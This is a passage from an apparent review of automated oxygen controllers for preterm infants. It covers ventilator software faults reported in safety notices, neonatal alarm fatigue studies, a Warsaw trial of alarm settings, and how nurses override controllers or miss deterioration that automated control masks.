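Another of the six could hide a real disconnection during high-frequency oscillation, in which the ventilator holds the lungs open at a steady average pressure and adds very fast pressure swings. The software detected a disconnection when either the average pressure or the size of the swings stayed below half its set value for 5 seconds. If the breathing tube came off while the flow sensor stayed attached, the sensor's resistance could keep the pressure too high for the software to detect the disconnection. Acutronic said the settings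 that allowed this were rare in practice, but they included any average pressure of about 10 cmH2O or lower.

Acutronic then changed the test for a disconnection, and the new test had the opposite problem, false alarms. According to Acutronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024), a leak of more than 40% could set off the disconnection alarm while the infant was still connected, if the pressure swings were large enough. Leaks around the breathing tube are common in preterm infants. The alarm also made the ventilator reduce the pressure swings until someone cleared the alarm, to avoid injuring the lungs when staff reconnected the tube. Much as in the Sophie case, the ventilator responded correctly to something that had not happened, so an infant whose tube had never come off could get too little ventilation.

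Acutronic advised hospitals to go back to the previous software version, which would bring back some known faults, including the weaker test for disconnection. It planned to fix those faults in one update and the false alarm in a later one.

None of these faults was in PRICO, but one may have affected its use. In 2021 Acutronic warned that the fabian HFO's screen and control knob could freeze when its SpO2 module was on, and that the ventilator might stop ventilating. A high-priority alarm would sound. Acutronic told staff not to enable the module. PRICO cannot work without SpO2 readings, so staff who followed that advice may have had to give up automated control. The same freeze could happen after 49 days of continuous running. A 32-bit millisecond counter returns to zero after about that long, though Acutronic does not give that as the cause.

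Dräger's Babylog VN600 had a fault that could produce incorrect alarms for high and low FiO2, and its ventilation unit could restart. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Babylog VN600 Ventilator* (2021) attributes the fault to software design. The recall began in April 2021, and the FDA closed it almost three years later. Here too the problem was in the ventilator's own software and alarms, and nothing indicates that an oxygen controller caused it.

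### Faults in the controls

Staff can override a controller only if the ventilator responds to them. Fritz Stephan's *Vigtig sikkerhedshenvisning for respirationsudstyr til familien SOPHIE 2020* (2025) describes two ways the Sophie 2020's touchscreen can fail. In one, the screen ignores touches, but staff can still use the rotary knob. In the other, the software registers touches that nobody made, and staff cannot operate the ventilator at all. Fritz Stephan advises moving the infant to another ventilator as soon as the infant's condition allows.

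The notice does not mention SPO2C. If the controller were running when the screen failed, it would presumably keep adjusting the oxygen, and the nurse could not suspend it or lower its limit. The only way to override it would be to change ventilators, which takes time and carries risks for a very small infant.

A faulty heating cable had a similar effect in one earlier case, according to Fritz Stephan's *Belangrijke veiligheidsinformatie met betrekking tot neonatale beademingsapparatuur uit de serie SOPHIE* (2023). Interference from the cable could activate the inputs for old control buttons that the Sophie 2020 no longer uses. A menu would then open and close by itself, hindering anyone trying to operate the ventilator.

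Other safety notices for the Sophie ventilator concern breathing support. Fritz Stephan's *Important safety information for the neonatal ventilator family SOPHIE (2020)* (2021) reports that an electronic component failed in one ventilator and cut an internal power supply. Such a failure stops ventilation, and in this case a high-priority alarm sounded. Fritz Stephan's *Consigne importante de sécurité pour les ventilateurs de la gamme SOPHIE* (2024) explains that very large leaks or false flow readings can cause irregular ventilation. Fritz Stephan issued *Urgent Field Safety for the neonatal ventilator family SOPHIE* (2025) in response to two cases of pressure loss in a combined ventilation mode. The Saudi regulator, SFDA (2025), lists a fault in which the ventilator may fail if staff display a third curve on its screen during non-invasive support.

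Sophie ventilators have been the subject of at least seven notices since 2019, only one of which concerns the oxygen controller, SPO2C. The count is crude because some Sophie ventilators may rarely or never run SPO2C, but it suggests that a nurse supervising automated control needs to watch for faults in the whole ventilator.

### Who noticed, and what could have alerted them

The notices often report how the manufacturer learned of a fault, but not who first noticed it at the bedside or what made that person suspicious. The last column of the table lists signals that do not depend on the faulty part. The notices recommend the oxygen analysers and patient monitors listed there, and the other signals are inferences from how each fault works.

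| Fault | How the manufacturer learned of it | Independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie, frozen SpO2 and pulse (2019) | Someone reported a case | Heart rate from chest electrodes, a second oximeter, a blood sample |
| SLE6000, wrong oxygen at 100% (2019) | Investigation of a reported incident | The infant's SpO2, a separate oxygen analyser |
| EVE NEO, too little oxygen (2026) | Someone reported the problem | The infant's SpO2, a separate oxygen analyser |
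| fabian, all alarms off (2021) | Internal testing | A patient monitor with its own alarms |
| fabian, missed disconnection (2021) | Not given | SpO2 and carbon dioxide monitors, a look at the tube |
| fabian, false disconnection (2024) | Not given | A look at the tube, a carbon dioxide monitor |
| Sophie 2020, touchscreen failure (2025) | Someone reported the problem | None needed once staff try to use it |
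| GE resuscitation blender, loose knob (2026) | Not given | A separate oxygen analyser, a check of the knob before use |

For the Babylog, a separate analyser would show whether an FiO2 alarm was true.

In at least half of these cases, the first warning came from outside the company, presumably from hospital staff. This is some evidence that people catch faults in these machines, but we can infer little from it about how often they catch them in time, because no notice is issued for a fault that nobody detects.

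An independent signal was available in principle for nearly every fault, but the right signal depends on the fault. SpO2 is a good check on a gas blender but cannot reveal a frozen oximeter. On the Sophie, the same oximeter supplied both the controller and the bedside monitor, so one fault could give both the software and the nurse a false reading. A second oximeter on another limb would help, and the sensor comparison described earlier suggests that this is feasible for at least some hours, although the two would need the same type of sensor to agree closely. The heart rate from the chest electrodes would be easier to use as a check because intensive care units already monitor it. Software could compare the signals continuously, whereas a nurse would have to think to do so.

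Automated control can also make SpO2 a weaker check on the blender. Suppose a blender delivers oxygen at 5 percentage points below its setting, and an infant needs 40%. Under manual control, SpO2 falls, an alarm may sound, and a nurse goes to the cot. A controller would raise the setting to 45%, and SpO2 would return to the target range. The only sign of the fault would be the higher setting, which staff could easily attribute to worsening lungs. None of the notices reports this, but it follows from how a feedback loop works.

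Another of the 2021 fabian faults affected breathing support through one type of nasal device. The ventilator delivered less pressure than staff had set while displaying more, and no alarm sounded. Acutronic acknowledged that an external monitor would show the infant getting worse, but that the clinician could not trace this to the ventilator because its display and logs would both be wrong. A clinician might even turn up the pressure or the oxygen in response.

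### What incident reports leave out

The fabian pressure fault illustrates one cause of under-reporting. Nobody can report a device fault without first recognising it, and a preterm infant can deteriorate for many other reasons. Excess oxygen is especially easy to miss because eye disease appears weeks later, and nobody is likely to connect it with a faulty reading on one night.

Reporting systems also cover hospitals unevenly. The FDA (2026) runs MedSun, a network that collects device reports from just over 300 American clinical facilities, a small share of the country's hospitals. Web searches turn up no American incident reports that name OxyGenie or CLiO2, but they don't reliably show what the FDA's adverse event database contains. Even a confirmed absence of reports would be hard to interpret without knowing how many American units use these controllers.

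Closer observation probably finds more faults. FiO2-C investigators recorded four serious software incidents while watching 539 infants under automated control, while the notices described above, which come from everyday use, include only one controller fault on a ventilator. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a single notice can cover many incidents and some incidents lead to no notice.

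Incident reports rarely include how long the devices were in use, so they usually can't be used to calculate a rate. SLE's notice is an exception, with an estimate that the oxygen fault would arise at least once in every 500,000 days of operation. In constant use, that is about once in 1,400 years for one ventilator, but once in less than a year and a half across 1,000 ventilators. The estimate comes from SLE's own risk assessment, which is not explained in the notice, and covers only this fault. For FiO2-C, a very rough rate can be calculated. If every infant in the automated group had used the controller for the 56 to 91 days expected in the protocol, there would have been one software incident per 7,500 to 12,000 days of use. Many infants must have used it for less time, so the true rate was probably higher.

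The number of notices is a poor way to compare manufacturers. A company that investigates complaints thoroughly and writes to its customers about small faults will issue more notices than one that does neither. The notices are also biased towards faults that an engineer can find and correct. A nurse who chooses the wrong target range, or leaves a controller running on a loose sensor, may harm an infant even though no part of the device has failed.

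The accounts are very short because manufacturers write them to tell users what to do next. Fritz Stephan's account of the frozen reading takes two sentences. It omits the infant's age and condition, the SpO2 value on the screen, the FiO2 limit and how long the values stayed frozen. It also leaves out whether an alarm sounded, who realised the reading was false, and whether the infant came to harm. A nurse may have spotted the problem within minutes, or the infant may have received too much oxygen for hours.

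## Can nurses still respond when so many alarms sound?

Nurses cannot go to the cot for every alarm, and do not try to. In a Dutch neonatal unit where researchers filmed the rooms, nurses who were elsewhere came within 90 seconds for about a quarter of critical alarms. The danger depends on which alarms they do not attend. The evidence suggests nurses mostly choose sensibly, but nearly all of it comes from units without automated oxygen control, where an alarm means something different.

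### The number of alarms

Bedside monitors in the University of Virginia's neonatal intensive care unit produced 3,263,590 alarms in 12 months, or about 8,900 a day, according to *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* (2016). High or low oxygen saturation (SpO2) caused 79% of them, and 55% of those SpO2 events lasted less than 15 seconds.

Another American unit logged 3,459,637 saturation alarms between January 2012 and July 2014. Costill (2015) reports in *Hyperoxia alarms in NICUs may impact patients negatively* that the unit narrowed its alarm limits to protect infants' eyes from excess oxygen, which raised the average from 78 alarms per patient-day to 105, an increase of a third. The unit then let staff adjust the high-saturation alarm limit for each infant, and the number of alarms fell.

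Averages for a whole unit understate the load from infants on extra oxygen. At the Mayo Clinic, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 2021) counted alarms only for infants whose oxygen was being adjusted by staff. Each infant set off 14 low-priority SpO2 alarms an hour that stopped by themselves. The paper's breakdown of alarm types implies a total of about 22 SpO2 alarms an hour per infant, or one every three minutes. A nurse with two such infants would hear one roughly every 80 seconds.

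Some alarms come from limits that should have been switched off. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms from 49 infants in a Kenyan unit, and 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. More than half of the saturation alarms were for readings above 96%. The infants had breathing support on only 28% of days, so many were presumably in room air, where a high reading needs no action. The protocol recommended disabling the upper limit for infants off oxygen, but staff did not do so consistently.

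### How many alarms need action

Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if someone is expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or reverse a deterioration. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, which cites this definition, reports that under 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable.

The Mayo team watched staff respond to SpO2 alarms in open-bay rooms for an hour. Of 179 low-priority alarms, 131 stopped by themselves, and 128 of those needed no action. Staff silenced the other 48, half of which needed action. Altogether, about 15% of the alarms needed action. An hour is a very short sample, and staff could see colleagues observing them.

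Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, used a stricter method at a children's hospital. Reviewers went through 210 hours of video and counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In the paediatric intensive care unit, 12.9% of vital-sign alarms were actionable, including 38.6% of SpO2 alarms and 1.0% of heart rate alarms. These patients were at least five months old, so the percentages may not apply to preterm infants. Still, the large number of saturation alarms is not a good reason to dismiss them.

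### Measuring alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a reduced response to alarms after exposure to many that need no action. Researchers usually measure it by asking nurses how they feel and what they do. This takes few resources, but it cannot show whether anyone responded late.

*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (Likos and Tanrıkulu, 2026) surveyed 175 nurses in neonatal and paediatric intensive care at two Turkish hospitals. The nurses scored an average of 15.5 out of 36 on a nine-item alarm fatigue scale covering stress from alarms, desensitisation and delayed responses. Those with higher scores gave more weight to staffing, communication and equipment as reasons for missed care, but the correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.27), and alarm fatigue accounted for only 4 to 7% of the variation in these ratings.

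The questionnaire had one part on how often nurses missed care and another on why, and those correlations use only the second part. They show that nurses who are more tired of alarms also complain more about working conditions, but a badly staffed unit could cause both. Likos and Tanrıkulu did not measure alarm counts or response times, and they acknowledge that the survey cannot establish cause.

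In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of 10 infants at Máxima Medical Centre in the Netherlands for about 2,400 hours. Each infant had a single room, and critical alarms, including any for SpO2 below 80%, also went to nurses' handheld devices. The monitors recorded 5,967 critical alarms. A nurse was already in the room for a median of 34% of the alarms on video. For the rest, a nurse came within 90 seconds 26% of the time, and those who came took a median of 55 seconds.

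Half of the desaturation alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room lasted 10 seconds or less, so most were over before anybody could have reached the cot. Nurses were more likely to come for longer alarms and for a slow heart rate. They responded more often to infants with infections or bleeding in the brain than to infants with chronic lung disease, whose desaturations are frequent and usually pass. They could also check other rooms' signals from a screen elsewhere, but these checks were not counted as responses in the camera data. In a questionnaire, only 23% of nurses said they go straight to the room for a critical alarm, close to the rate the cameras recorded.

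The odds of a response to a ventilator alarm were about a third of those for a desaturation alarm, which is concerning because the ventilator alarms included disconnected circuits and problems with the breathing tube. Joshi and colleagues think that nurses give ventilator alarms little weight unless the patient monitor also sounds.

Bonafide and colleagues compared nurses' response times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours, and found that nurses took longer to respond when there had been more of these alarms. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patient was. A nurse might also reasonably decide to respond less quickly to a patient whose last 80 alarms required no action.

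Later research at the same hospital supports the idea that nurses distinguish urgent alarms from others. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), only 50 of 11,745 alarms were critical, and nurses responded to those in about a minute on average. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) gives a mean of over 10 minutes for all alarms. In Swedish emergency departments, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues found in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) that staff took only one second longer to confirm a high-severity alarm for every 128 extra alarms an hour.

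Evidence of harm is even weaker. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, most of which relied on nurses' own reports. The review describes deaths linked to alarms, including one after surgery in which staff had turned the alarms off and not turned them back on. It excluded studies of patients under 18, so it provides no direct evidence about newborns. At the Mayo Clinic, 9% of staff who answered a survey said they had seen a patient harmed because of alarm fatigue, but nobody checked those cases.

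### Longer averaging or a longer delay

A unit can reduce alarms without changing the alarm limits by lengthening either the oximeter's averaging time, which smooths the reading, or the alarm delay, which postpones the alarm without affecting the reading.

The Virginia researchers compared longer averaging with an alarm delay, using recordings from 10 infants with very low birth weight. Increasing the averaging time from 2 to 16 seconds would have cut the number of SpO2 alarms by 53%, but the average alarm would have lasted 2.15 times as long. The total time in alarm would therefore have stayed about the same (0.47 × 2.15 = 1.01). Keeping the 2-second averaging and adding a 15-second delay would have cut the number of alarms by 67%.

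Suppose that SpO2 drops instantly from 93% to 75%, stays there, and then recovers instantly. The low alarm limit is 88%, and the oximeter takes a simple average.

| Setting | Lowest reading in a 10-second dip | Alarm for a 10-second dip | Alarm for a 30-second dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second averaging, no delay | 75% | Lasts 11 seconds | Starts after 1 second, lasts 31 |
| 16-second averaging, no delay | 82% | Lasts 17 seconds | Starts after 4 seconds, lasts 37 |
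| 2-second averaging, 15-second delay | 75% | None | Starts after 16 seconds, lasts 16 |

Longer averaging makes the short dip look shallower, and the alarm continues after the infant has recovered because the average still includes earlier low readings. A delay removes the short alarm and keeps the true reading on the screen, but the alarm for the long dip sounds 12 seconds later than with averaging.

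The delay is usually the better choice, and it also does not alter the readings that a controller uses. On OxyGenie, staff can change only the delay of the two settings.

The Dutch unit filmed by Joshi and colleagues later tried this combination. *Optimisation of clinical workflow and monitor settings safely reduces alarms* (Varisco, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2021) reports that the unit shortened averaging for the critical saturation alarm from 10 to 4 seconds and lengthened the delay from 10 to 20 seconds. Alarms for SpO2 of 80% or less fell from 27.7 to 13.1 per patient-day. Time at those levels also fell, from 2.2% to 1.4%, so the new settings did not reduce alarms only by leaving dips unreported.

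The fall in alarms cannot be credited to the new settings alone. The unit also sent live signals to nurses' handheld devices, retrained the nurses, and told them to pause alarms before handling an infant, which by itself would reduce the number of alarms. Three of the paper's authors worked for Philips, which supplied the alarm system.

### What an alarm means when a controller is running

Under manual control, a low-SpO2 alarm prompts the nurse to consider giving more oxygen. Under automated control, the controller has usually increased the oxygen before the alarm sounds. Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska (2019), in *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, point out that the alarm then means SpO2 is out of range despite the controller's adjustments. The nurse should therefore look for a problem the controller cannot fix, such as a sensor that needs moving,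 an infant who needs rousing, or an incorrect baseline oxygen level.

This makes each alarm more informative, as long as the alarm is delayed enough for a change in FiO2 to work, which can take half a minute or more. An alarm that sounds after 10 seconds mostly signals a dip that the controller is already treating. A nurse who hears many of these learns to expect the controller to correct the dip, as it usually does, and may not respond when it can't.

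A long delay before the SpO2 alarm sounds is also a problem when an infant stops breathing and needs rousing, though heart-rate or apnoea alarms may bring the nurse sooner.

### The Warsaw trial

Warakomska and colleagues tested how far alarms could be relaxed under automated control. Their eight-bed unit in Warsaw already used CLiO2 as standard for intubated infants who needed oxygen. The usual target range was 88 to 95%. The trial compared two alarm strategies:

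- Tight: alarms at about 87% and 96%, just outside the target range, with a 30-second delay.
- Loose: alarms at about 85% and 98%, with a 90-second delay.

Each infant started on a randomly chosen strategy and switched to the other every 24 hours for up to six days. The researchers enrolled 26 infants over 13 months and analysed the 21 who completed at least two days, with a total of 49 days under each strategy. Both arms had automated control, so the trial cannot show how many alarms the controller prevents.

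| Outcome (median per infant) | Loose | Tight |
|---|---|---|
| SpO2 alarms per hour | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Time with any alarm sounding | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Time below 80% SpO2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Time above 98% on extra oxygen | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Episodes below 80% lasting over a minute, per day | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Episodes above 98% lasting over a minute, per day | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Manual changes to FiO2 per day | 2 | 2 |

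SpO2 alarms fell by 69%, from about 125 to 38 a day for each infant. The 95% interval for the reduction was 1.6 to 3.7 alarms an hour, so the effect on noise is not in doubt. There was no significant difference in time at the extremes, which was only three or four minutes a day under either strategy. (The abstract gives these times as under 0.1%, which does not match the results table.)

The safety result is much weaker than the alarm result. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large fall in alarms and say it was too small to detect subtle differences in safety. Only 14 episodes above 98% lasted three minutes or more, and 11 of them happened under the loose strategy. If each episode were equally likely to fall under either strategy, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, and more often if several episodes came from the same infant. Chance is therefore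 a plausible explanation, but it is also plausible that an earlier alarm would have brought a nurse to turn the oxygen down.

The infants were also relatively easy to look after, because most were intubated and in their first week of life, when oxygen levels tend to be steadier than later on non-invasive support. Staff knew which strategy was in use, so they may have watched more closely on days with loose alarms. The researchers excluded seven days because the alarms had the wrong settings, and they registered the trial only after it had finished. The trial took place in one unit, whose nurses had used the controller for years.

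The trial also changed the limits and the delay together, so we can't tell which change mattered. Warakomska and colleagues expected the 90-second delay alone to remove all but a few high and low alarms a day. They suspect that most of the remaining alarms, one or two an hour, were for a poor or lost signal. If so, the nurse's main job when an alarm sounds under loose settings is to check the sensor.

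### Where to put the limits

Blood samples offer some guidance on which SpO2 values should trigger an alarm. In *Thresholds for oximetry alarms and target range in the NICU*, Bachman, Iyer and colleagues (2020) paired 26,162 SpO2 readings with arterial oxygen pressures measured at the same moment in ventilated infants on extra oxygen at a Los Angeles hospital.

The risk of severely low blood oxygen (40 mm Hg or less) was 10 to 13% at 87 to 89% SpO2, 20% at 86% and 25% at 85%. The risk of severely high blood oxygen (100 mm Hg or more) depended on maturity. For infants under 33 weeks' postmenstrual age, it was 4% at 96% SpO2, 14% at 97% and 25% at 98%. For those past 36 weeks, it was 20% at 96%. A single upper SpO2 limit for the whole unit therefore suits some infants badly. Doctors took the blood samples for clinical reasons, so the exact risks may differ in infants who seemed well.

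Bachman and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer between the alarm limit and the level that causes real concern, and using a longer delay when the buffer is wider. The loose strategy in Warsaw instead combined the longest delay with limits of about 85% and 98%, where the risk is already marked in preterm infants. With a 90-second delay, the alarm also sounds too late to prevent the minute-long dips that the Canadian Oxygen Trial linked to later death and disability. Warakomska and colleagues accept that 60 seconds might suit the widest limits better. Tight limits with a long delay would follow Bachman and colleagues' advice and might remove nearly as many alarms, but the Warsaw trial did not test that combination.

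According to Bachman and colleagues, European guidelines recommend, on weak evidence, setting alarms close to the target range, while the American Academy of Pediatrics prefers a looser low alarm. Neither recommendation accounts for the averaging time or the delay.

### Do fewer alarms restore attention?

The case for cutting alarms assumes that nurses will respond better to those that remain. Few studies have tested this, and the results are not encouraging. The Mayo unit widened its alarm limits to 86% and 97%, lengthened alarm delays and tried a new sensor, and self-resolving alarms fell from 14 to 5 an hour. Infants still spent 50% of the time in the target range, so the extra alarms had apparently not been improving control. But the share of staff who had seen alarm fatigue delay the response to an urgent situation barely changed, from 37% to 34%. The share who had heard parents worry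 about slow responses did fall, from 51% to 32%.

Other units report similar results. Groenendaal, Reiss and colleagues (2025), in *The physiological effects of an adjusted alarm architecture*, found no significant change in critical events after a neonatal unit filtered and delayed its alarms. Nurses there still said that they received too many alarms and occasionally missed some. The pilot study *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* reached that conclusion even though alarms in an adult intensive care unit fell by about a quarter, from 64,500 to 49,319. At Máxima, the proportion of alarms that nurses silenced stayed the same.

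These units may not have cut alarms enough, or surveys may be too insensitive to detect a change. The number of alarms may also be only part of the problem. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, intensive care nurses responded 15 to 23% faster after their unit introduced a simple reminder about good alarm practice. This suggests a unit can improve responses without first reducing alarms.

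Alarms that need no action can still be useful. The nurses Joshi and colleagues surveyed said they rarely respond to low-priority alarms but wanted to keep them. A nurse can tell from a run of minor alarms that an infant is having a bad night. Joshi and colleagues suggest showing these alarms on a screen without sound.

This matters more with a controller. The nurses in Warsaw changed the oxygen by hand only about twice a day, so they had few other oxygen-related reasons to go to the cot. Loose settings removed nearly 90 alarms a day per infant. Most of those alarms probably required no action, but each was also a prompt to check the infant, the sensor and the FiO2. Warakomska and colleagues knew that this could encourage over-reliance, but they looked for it only in the infants' oxygen levels and did not record how often nurses checked on the infants or how quickly they came.

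A unit that relaxes its SpO2 alarms could replace some of them with more useful ones. Máxima added an alarm that turns critical when a milder saturation alarm has lasted five minutes, which catches a slow problem without reporting every brief dip. Under automated control, an alarm for rising FiO2 would probably be even more useful, since it could alert nurses to worsening lungs when the added oxygen is keeping SpO2 steady.

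## When do clinicians take control back, and can they tell when they should?

Staff rarely take control back from a controller. In studies that counted manual oxygen changes, staff made between zero and about six a day per infant. Those counts do not show whether staff stepped in at the right moments, or how often they should have but did not. The need to step in is hardest to recognise when an infant is getting sicker but the SpO2 on the screen stays normal.

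### Ways of taking over

A clinician overrides the controller by changing or suspending what it is doing. The smallest override is to change FiO2 by hand while leaving the controller on. This suits a brief need, because the controller soon resumes adjusting FiO2 (after 30 seconds on OxyGenie). A nurse can also change the target range or, on some devices, the FiO2 limits. If neither is enough, the nurse can switch to manual control.

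CLiO2 works from a baseline FiO2 and seldom goes below it. Salverda (2022), in *Outcomes after automated oxygen control for preterm infants*, explains that this baseline falls too slowly when an infant suddenly improves, for example after surfactant. The controller waits at least five minutes between updates, limits the new value to within 10% of the current baseline, and then averages the two, so the baseline can fall by at most 5% per update. If an infant's need fell from 50% oxygen to 25%, the baseline would take at least 14 updates, or 70 minutes, to catch up. Staff at Leiden got round this by setting the oxygen by hand and resetting the controller, which then used their setting as its baseline. This is a good use of an override because the nurse knows about the surfactant and the controller works only from its readings.

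Sometimes control returns to the nurse automatically. According to Salverda, CLAC sounds an alarm and stops working if SpO2 falls very low, and PRICO sounds an alarm and pauses when it reaches a limit of the FiO2 range that staff have set. IntellO2 reverts to a backup FiO2 after two minutes without a signal. A nurse may therefore have to take over when the infant is at its worst, with little time to work out what the controller has been doing.

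Apnoea is the clearest reason for clinicians to step in, because more oxygen may not be enough. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* points out that a controller cannot determine whether SpO2 is falling because the infant has stopped breathing.

Some overrides are probably mistakes. The same review describes a common belief at the bedside that automated control gives more oxygen than manual control. Of the five crossover trials it cites on this point, three found no significant difference in FiO2, one found less oxygen under automated control, and one found more. Nurses also tend to keep infants near the top of the target range, while most controllers aim for the middle. A nurse used to seeing a saturation of 95% may think a steady 92% is too low and turn up the oxygen for an infant who does not need it.

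### How often staff step in

Stewart and MacVicar report that in Plottier and colleagues' study of the OxyGenie algorithm, staff changed FiO2 by hand 0.24 times an hour with the controller and 2.3 times an hour without it. They also report 64 changes an hour for the automated periods, but the controller presumably made these. The table converts the available figures to changes per day.

| Study | Manual changes per infant per day, automated control | Manual changes per infant per day, manual control |
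|---|---|---|
| Plottier and colleagues, OxyGenie algorithm | About 6 | About 55 |
| Rocha's trial, PRICO | 0 | 4 |
| Warakomska and colleagues, CLiO2 | 2 | Not tested |
| 45 infants on CPAP, no controller | Not tested | 25 |

Plottier's figures come from four-hour periods, while the others are medians from longer periods. Most other trials also showed reductions, including *Closed-loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants*, which tested more mature infants. But Kaltsogianni and colleagues report that the reduction in the trial of the faster version of CLAC could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

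The column for manual control varies much more than the column for automated control. Nurses made 4 changes a day in Rocha's trial and the equivalent of 55 in Plottier's, so a controller might save a nurse four changes a day in one unit and nearly fifty in another. The difference probably reflects how unstable the infants were and how closely each unit followed its target range.

A low count of manual changes under automated control may mean either that the controller is doing so well that there is nothing to correct, or that staff are not watching it. In Rocha's trial the median infant was in range for the whole day, so we would expect a median of zero manual changes from attentive staff, but also from staff who never looked at the ventilator.

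In Plottier's study, infants under automated control were outside the target range for about a fifth of the time, and staff made roughly one manual change per infant in each four-hour period. Staff may have watched the other deviations and correctly left them to the controller, but they may also have missed some. To find out, researchers would have to record when nurses looked at the screen or the infant, as well as when they changed a setting. They would also need someone to judge afterwards which deviations required a nurse to intervene.

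### How a steady reading can hide a sicker infant

Several reviews warn that automated control can mask deterioration. For example, if an infant on 30% oxygen develops an infection, the lungs work less well and the same amount of oxygen produces a lower SpO2. Under manual control, an alarm sounds and a nurse turns up the oxygen. After doing this three or four times in an hour, the nurse knows something has changed and calls a doctor.

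Under automated control, the software makes the same increases. SpO2 stays at 92%, the SpO2 alarm stays silent, and by the end of the shift the infant is on 45% oxygen. The rising FiO2 on the screen is evidence of illness, but nobody has had to act on it. The SpO2 alarm becomes informative again only when the controller cannot add enough oxygen. By then the infant is sicker and may have gone several hours without antibiotics.

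The usual reply is that staff should watch FiO2. Salverda, Cramer and colleagues suggest an alarm that sounds when the baseline oxygen need rises above a threshold. One of the units that produced *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* trains its staff to follow CLiO2's baseline and alerts doctors if it trends upwards by more than 5%.

Salverda goes further in the propositions attached to his thesis, calling automated control "an objective indicator of clinical status". Staff at Leiden used the baseline, together with the size and frequency of the controller's changes, to judge how an infant was doing. The reasoning is good. Under manual control, FiO2 depends partly on who is on duty and how busy they are. If a controller holds SpO2 steady by a fixed method, a change in FiO2 says more about the infant's lungs. But the thesis does not test this. Its studies compare oxygen levels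 and later health, and none measures how soon staff recognised that an infant was ill. (SLE funded the studies.)

An average FiO2 should show worsening lungs clearly, but it is a poor measure of apnoea. Suppose a controller adds 15 percentage points of oxygen for one minute each time an infant on 30% oxygen stops breathing. One apnoea an hour would raise the hourly average to 30.25%, and ten would raise it to 32.5%. More frequent apnoea can be an early sign of infection, yet a tenfold increase would move the average by only 2.25 points. The frequency of the controller's changes would show the increase much better, as would an ordinary apnoea or heart-rate alarm.

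Staff in UK neonatal units have reported one case in which automated oxygen control masked episodes of desaturation. Salverda, Cramer and colleagues had earlier written that nobody had reported such a case. It appears in *Survey of closed-loop automated oxygen control systems in neonatal intensive care units* (2022), for which Kaltsogianni, Dassios and colleagues asked every neonatal unit in the UK about automated control in 2021, and 98% replied. Staff at the 19 units that used it also reported two cases in which movement or a displaced sensor produced poor readings and the controller wrongly increased the oxygen.

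The survey does not describe the masked case, so the infant may have had a serious illness or a few brief dips. It also does not give the number of infants treated, so nobody can calculate a rate. The true number of cases could easily be higher, because staff can report masking only if they later notice it.

Indirect evidence from the FiO2-C trial suggests that masking does not cause many deaths, at least in units taking part in a trial. If masking often delayed treatment for infection or bowel disease, more infants under automated control should have died or developed severe disease, but *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* found no such increase. The trial cannot show whether doctors started treatment a few hours late.

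Rocha considers masking "no longer a real issue" once staff are used to the technology, but cites earlier reviews for this rather than a measurement. Experience probably helps if staff have learned to read the FiO2 trend, but they could equally learn from experience that the controller is nearly always right.

### One hospital's rules

Only 6 of the 19 British units that used automated control had a written guideline for it. Helse Bergen's *Automatisk oksygenkontroll* (2026) is one such guideline from outside Britain, written for the neonatal unit at Haukeland University Hospital in Norway. The unit uses both OxyGenie and PRICO, with a target saturation range of 90 to 94%.

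Nurses in Bergen may stop automated control without waiting for a doctor if it is not working for the infant. If an infant has frequent apnoeas that need vigorous stimulation, staff must consider stopping the controller, since it may give too much oxygen. Under the protocol, they should discuss this with a doctor or a colleague.

The two controllers need different kinds of supervision.

| | OxyGenie | PRICO |
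|---|---|---|
| Range of FiO2 | Set by the software, up to 40 points either side of the average need | Set by staff, no more than 20 points wide |
| Warning that oxygen need is rising | Alarm at 20% above the average need | Alarm and pause at the edge of the range |
| Extra oxygen for a short time | Manual change lasting 30 seconds | Flush, set 20% above the average need |
| Oximeters on the infant | One is enough if the ventilator sends its reading to the monitor | Two |

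(The pause at the edge of PRICO's range comes from Salverda's description of the device, not from the protocol.)

Suppose an infant needs 30% oxygen on average and staff have set PRICO's range at 25 to 45%. If the infant gets worse and needs 50%, PRICO stops at 45% and someone has to come to the bedside. Under the protocol, staff are expected to review the range often and perhaps change it several times in a shift. The limits add work and may delay oxygen for an infant who suddenly needs more, but they also make a nurse check how much the infant needs.

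If OxyGenie's "20%" means percentage points, as seems likely, the FiO2 alarm for an infant who needs 30% oxygen on average would sound at 50%, so a rise to 45% would not set it off. OxyGenie also keeps updating the average. If the infant's need rises slowly and each new shift resets the alarm to 20 points above the latest average, the infant could go from 30% to 60% over a few days without an FiO2 alarm.

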